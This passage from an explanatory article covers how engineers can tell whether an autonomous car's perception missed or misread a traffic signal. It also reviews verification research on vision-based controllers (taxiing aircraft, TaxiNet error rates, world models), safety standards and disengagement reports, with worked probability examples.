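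The red circles are a direct test because the researchers changed the picture and the decisions changed. Why the decisions changed is less certain. The generator represented the circles as traffic-light blobs, which Shi and colleagues take as confirmation that the driving network mistook them for traffic lights. But the blobs only show how the generator represents the picture. The driving network may instead have learned to brake for any red object in front, including brake lights.

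### Missed or misread?

The methods differ in what access they need and how finely they can divide perception. The last row of the table gives the overwriting test for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Need for a simulator | Can it separate missed from misread inside one network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCA | messages between components | reruns the drive and supplies ideal outputs | no |
| IRCA | output of every perception module | the same, though logs can supply correct outputs on a real car | only if the network outputs labelled objects |
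| Editing DriveInsight's inputs | structured inputs | supplies the light's state and reruns the drive | no |
| Editing images with blobs | images and decisions, plus gradients for the shares | none for single images, but the generator must be realistic | sometimes |
| Overwriting test | hidden states with separate factors | can supply correct values | yes, if presence and colour are separate |

DVCA and IRCA suit modular systems. A company could run both on its own software, but a regulator without access to the messages between components could not. Both depend on the simulator reproducing the original failure. If a car ran a dim red light on the road but the lamp is brighter in the simulator, the simulated car will stop before anyone changes anything.

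For a single network, editing images is the most promising of these methods because it needs no labelled coordinates inside the network. But the obvious edits don't show whether the network missed the light or mistook its colour. If a network drives through a dim red light, it will probably also drive on when an engineer removes the light or turns it green. Making the light brighter may stop the car, but that could be because the network now detects the light or because it now identifies the colour correctly.

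An engineer would learn more by using the edited images as references, comparing the braking score for the failed scene with the scores for the same scene without the light and with a green light. In the car with two numbers, the score p + s is 0 without a light and 1 with a green one, so a score of 0 in the failed scene means the car missed the signal, and a score of 1 means it misread the signal. The scores are the same whether the car stores p and s or u and v, so this comparison works even when the representation is entangled.

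A real network may give the same score with a green light as with no light, and the engineer would then have to compare hidden states instead. If the failed scene's hidden state is much closer to the one without a light than to the one with a green light, the network probably missed the signal. Changing from p and s to u and v preserves these distances too, but a general mixing of the coordinates can stretch some differences and shrink others. A dim light and the generator's errors also change the hidden state, so the engineer would first need to test the comparison on scenes where the answer is known.

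## What attribution could add to verification

Verification means showing, by proof or by statistical evidence under stated assumptions, that a system meets a stated requirement. For the car with two numbers and the requirement "stop at red", the proof is one line. The car brakes whenever the sum of the two numbers is at least 1.5, and a red light gives p = 1 and s = 1, which sum to 2, so the car brakes. It still brakes if both numbers drop to 0.75, so there is some margin.

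The proof assumes the correct values of p and s, but a real car has to get them from a camera. "Stop at red" is a requirement about factors of the scene, such as the colour of the light and the distance to the stop line, but a driving network receives pixels. Verification tools for neural networks can check that every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. To use one here, an engineer would have to specify the set of all images that show a red light for the car's lane, and nobody knows how to do that.

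Much of the research on this obstacle uses an easier task, which is keeping an aircraft near the centreline while it taxis.

### Proofs over a generator's inputs

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced an aircraft's camera with a network that generates images. The aircraft is a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator, with the camera on its wing. A control network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

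1. The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images. It produces a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading error, plus two latent numbers for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
2. They connected the generator to the control network, which gave them a single network with four inputs instead of 128.
3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell could produce, whatever the latent numbers.
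4. They used these angles to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, including too many rather than too few, and so which starting cells could lead off the runway.

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It is also guaranteed to be near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, probably because the aircraft has no time to turn.

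All this holds only for images the generator can produce. To check how many real situations that covers, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. In the worst match, the edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. But the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day for later work. They also excluded the outer part of the latent range, where the generator often produced faulty images.

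This distance would be a poor check for traffic lights. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, and a faraway light may fill only one pixel, so an image that shows the light in the wrong colour could count as a close match. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) makes the general point that images with similar pixels can come from very different physical states.

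The two latent numbers also have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't translate "between −0.8 and 0.8" into a range of lighting. Peper, Mao and colleagues argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) that this lack of physical meaning limits the use of such models in safety verification.

### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) supply that link in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their generator is a world model, a network that learns to produce observations of an environment. The car's state determines the geometry of each image, and a few latents that stand for physical quantities, such as lighting, determine its appearance. They trained the model on simulated images with known states and latents, so it did not have to learn the factors from unlabelled data.

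They tested their verification method on a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. They divided this range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images, generator and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, earlier generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
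| Colour, world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The researchers have analysed only three of the undecided colour cells so far. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a problem with only two state variables.

A cell can be unsafe without any failure of perception. The car in this benchmark can brake at 7.93 metres per second squared at most, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In about 32% of the grid, the car is too fast and too close to stop even with a perfect estimate of the distance. These are most of the unsafe cells, which make up about 35% of the grid.

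Engineers could sort out the rest by verifying the same car again with the true distance in place of the camera's estimate. If a cell becomes safe, the failure depended on a perception error. If it stays unsafe, the braking policy or the physics is enough to explain the failure. This would apply an overwriting test to a whole range of situations at once instead of to one recorded drive. The same tools would work because Akinwande and colleagues treat a car that knows its exact state as a special case of one with a camera.

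The proofs still cover only the world model, not a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the model on simulated images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. For the colour version, they also swapped the benchmark's perception network for one that is easier to verify, though the original type was more than twice as accurate at estimating distance.

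The latents rescale and shift whole layers of the image, which suits a change such as dusk better than a patch of glare over a single lamp. A deterministic world model, which produces exactly one image for each state, is easier to verify but leaves out all such variation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that even a deterministic image model adds error to the computed bounds at every step.

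### Measured error rates in place of perception

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did not use a model of the images. They studied TaxiNet, a perception network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and counted how often it mistook one position or heading for another. These are the results for heading.

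| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates and a similar set for position replace the camera and the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft into a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

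The published rates are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft on the centreline that points straight ahead wrongly turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet reads its heading as left. It is now right of the centreline and points right. If it turns right again, it exceeds 35 degrees, and the probability of that is 0.037. The chance of turning too far within two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. (A first turn to the left adds almost nothing.)

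The second wrong turn happens only if TaxiNet misreads both the position and the heading. A correct reading of either would prevent it, so each misreading is a but-for cause on that step. An engineer can see this from the model without rerunning anything, because the model has separate error rates for position and heading, but could not see it from TaxiNet's overall accuracy.

The 0.037 comes from multiplying the error rates for position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two errors as independent to keep the model simple, and note that rates for each combination would be more precise. But a single blurred image could cause both errors. If every reading of "right" as "left" came with a wrong position, the 0.037 would become 0.107 and the chance of turning too far would rise from 1% to 2.8%.

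They also assume that each new image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. This matters most for a safeguard they added, a set of rules that checks some of the network's internal values. If the check fails, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images pass, and TaxiNet reads the heading correctly on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. With independent draws, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But if low sun made the first picture fail, the next nine would probably fail too, and the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

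### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much depends on such persistent conditions. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network read the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given that it almost certainly starts on the centreline and points straight ahead.

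| Lighting in the first and last 20 steps | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The earlier method, shown in the last row, pooled all the images. It overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. With separate rates, an operator could decide to taxi only in daylight.

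Watson and colleagues also give a rule for cases where the order of the conditions isn't known in advance. Suppose the probability of failure in any 20-step period is at most ε, whatever the lighting, and each period ends in a state where the same bound holds for the next period. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01 and ten periods, the probability is at most 9.6%.

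The rates may still be wrong in a new place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each rate with an interval and computes the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the true rates there fall inside the intervals. The resulting guarantee has two parts. For example, there might be a 95% probability that a new city fits the model and, if it does, at least a 99.9% chance that a trip is safe. So far the researchers have tried this only on a synthetic task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

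### A failure rate for red lights

Error rates like these can also show which cause of red-light failures most needs repair. Suppose a car fails at red lights at the following invented rates per encounter.

| Cause | Rate now | If misreadings halve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Misread signal | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Misused reading | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 0.00035 | 0.00025 |

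The car now runs about one red light in 2,900, and would run one in 4,000 after the repair. Halving the misused readings instead would only reduce the rate to about one in 3,100. An engineer who knows the total rate but not its causes can't tell which repair would achieve more.

The rates must count only errors that make the car run the light, because a car that misreads a red light while waiting behind another vehicle may do no harm. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes this point about vision failures in general and looks for the states from which they lead to an unsafe outcome.

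We can add the rates even if the causes are not independent, as long as each failure counts under exactly one cause. Multiplying rates does require independence. Suppose the car misreads 1% of its frames and runs a red light only if it misreads three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. But sun glare can make the car misread several consecutive frames, so the true probability could be much higher.

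Now suppose that on one approach in 5,000, low sun behind the signal spoils every frame. The car then misreads all three frames at least 200 times as often as it would if the errors were independent. The overall share of misread frames can still be 1%, because glare accounts for only a small part of it. A company that measured only the error rate on individual frames would not notice any difference.

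Proofs that cover a whole range of conditions avoid this problem. Akinwande and colleagues allow any lighting within the range at every step, including the worst. But the proof must then also cover sequences of lighting that would never occur on a road, so it may fail for a car that is safe in practice.

### How many red lights a test needs

A company could also ignore the causes and simply count failures. If the true failure rate is r and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001, the company needs enough encounters to make this probability at most 0.05 when r = 0.0001:

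n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

So it needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, the number rises to about 47,000.

Glare also undermines this calculation. A car that drives west at sunset may meet ten signals with the sun behind them, and either pass all ten tests or fail all ten. If all the encounters came in groups of ten like this, 30,000 of them would count as only 3,000 independent ones, and the company could claim only that the rate was below about 0.001.

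Attribution does not reduce the number of tests. Suppose the company divides its limit of 0.0001 equally among the three causes and wants to be 95% confident that all three rates are low enough. If it also divides the 5% chance of error equally, it needs about 123,000 tests without a failure for each cause.

These separate tests can be much cheaper than testing the whole car. To test whether the planner misuses correct readings, engineers can give it the correct colour and distance in simulation, without images. Tests for missed and misread signals can use recorded images of red lights that people have labelled. Only the test of the whole car requires it to approach 30,000 red lights, and the company would have to repeat that test after every software update that might affect the result. With separate tests, the evidence about perception still holds after a change to the planner, provided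 the perception software has not changed and the new planner needs the same information from it.

### What the safety standards require

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing in the car has broken. Two of its terms correspond closely to the problem of attribution. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition is something in the driving situation that turns such an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Developers have to look for both, reduce the risk, and show that the risk from known and unknown hazardous situations is acceptably low.

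For example, low sun behind a traffic light is a triggering condition. The insufficiency may be a detector that misses the signal because it needs more contrast, or a classifier that misreads the signal because it can't tell washed-out colours apart. It may also be a planner that proceeds when the colour is unknown, which is probably a gap in the specification. A test report that records only that the car ran red lights at sunset gives the triggering condition but not the insufficiency that needs repair.

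ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and the older standard for faults, ISO 26262, to components that use AI. It covers a component's safety requirements, its training and test data, and the argument that it is safe enough. Neither standard requires a disentangled representation. A developer can also meet their requirement for causal analysis with the logs of a modular system, or with reruns like those in DVCA and IRCA.

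### What disengagement reports contain

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every disengagement and describe its cause. In a study for the US Department of Transportation, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed the 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. The state does not provide a list of causes, so each company writes its own descriptions, and many reuse them. The number of distinct descriptions was only about 4% of the number of reports.

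Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions into categories by hand.

| Category | Share of reports with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| Perception | 17% |
| System hardware and software | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localization | 9% |
| Causes outside the system | 1% |

If the reports are right, misused readings, including errors of prediction and planning, caused more disengagements than missed and misread signals did. But a human driver started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution, and the company then had to say what the software had been doing wrong. Khan and colleagues call the causes they found functional insufficiencies, not root causes.

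The shares also depend heavily on who was testing. Planning fell from 30% of the reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 30%. Over the same period, Apple's share of the reports fell from 73% to 49%. Companies also differ in what they count. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and leaves out cases in which nothing bad would have happened.

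The categories are too broad to separate a missed red light from a misread one. One is "inaccurate traffic light detection at intersection", and another combines traffic lights with stop lines. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review distinguishes missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly classified objects, but it puts traffic lights, signs and lane markings together under "wrong recognition".

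The reports therefore can't supply the rates in the invented table, and the fields that Khan and colleagues list don't include how many red lights a car encountered. They suggest their categories as a template for future reports. For traffic lights, a more useful template would include whether the car had a record of the light when it committed to entering the intersection, what colour it had recorded, and what it planned to do. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar information about its crashes.

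### When nobody has verified the encoder

If a representation has separate coordinates for presence and colour, engineers can split the safety argument into two parts. They prove that the planner brakes whenever the coordinates are close enough to their correct values, and they gather evidence that the encoder keeps them that close. Peper, Miao and colleagues call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For the car with two numbers, the first part is the proof that it brakes if p and s are both at least 0.75, and the second is the claim that every red light gives values that high.

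The first part does not need disentanglement, because the version that stores u and v has an even simpler condition for braking. Separate coordinates help when a test of the second part fails, because correcting them one at a time shows which part of perception was at fault.

One objection is that the second part restates the original problem. Checking that every red light gives a high enough p and s would require specifying the set of possible images, which nobody can do. Proofs of identifiability don't settle the matter, because they don't cover the encoder that a company actually trained.

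The objection is correct, but the remaining problem is easier to test than the original one. People can agree on whether a photograph shows a red light, so they can check the encoder against labels. They would find it much harder to agree on the one correct path through a junction. The evidence will still be statistical and will hold only for conditions like those in the test images.

A faulty encoder can also attribute failures to the wrong cause. Suppose a quarter of the failures the company records as misreadings are really missed signals. The true rate of misreadings is then 0.00015 instead of 0.0002, and halving it reduces the total failure rate to 0.000275 rather than the expected 0.00025. The company would need about 1.6 million encounters to clearly distinguish this shortfall from chance, so it should test the attributions on failures with a known cause, for example by covering or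 recolouring a signal on a test track.

### Factors that nobody listed

The other serious objection is that a proof over a list of factors covers only the factors on the list. Watson and colleagues could separate bright from dark taxiways because someone already suspected that lighting mattered, and their method relies on an expert to name the conditions. If nobody had thought of wet tarmac, its effect would have been spread over the rates for both bright and dark taxiways, and the computed risk for a rainy night could have been far too low. Waymo's school bus violations continued after its fix, a reminder that a company can repair the cause it identified and still have others to find.

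More detailed attribution can make this worse if it gives engineers too much confidence in their list. A separate category for unexplained failures helps, as long as engineers don't force every failure into a named cause.

Testing the whole car provides a check on the separate tests, because it counts every failure, whether or not the cause is on the list. In the invented example, the separate tests predict 35 failures in 100,000 red lights. If the car had 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Either one of the measured rates is too low for real roads or something outside the list is causing failures, and engineers would have to examine the individual drives to find out which.
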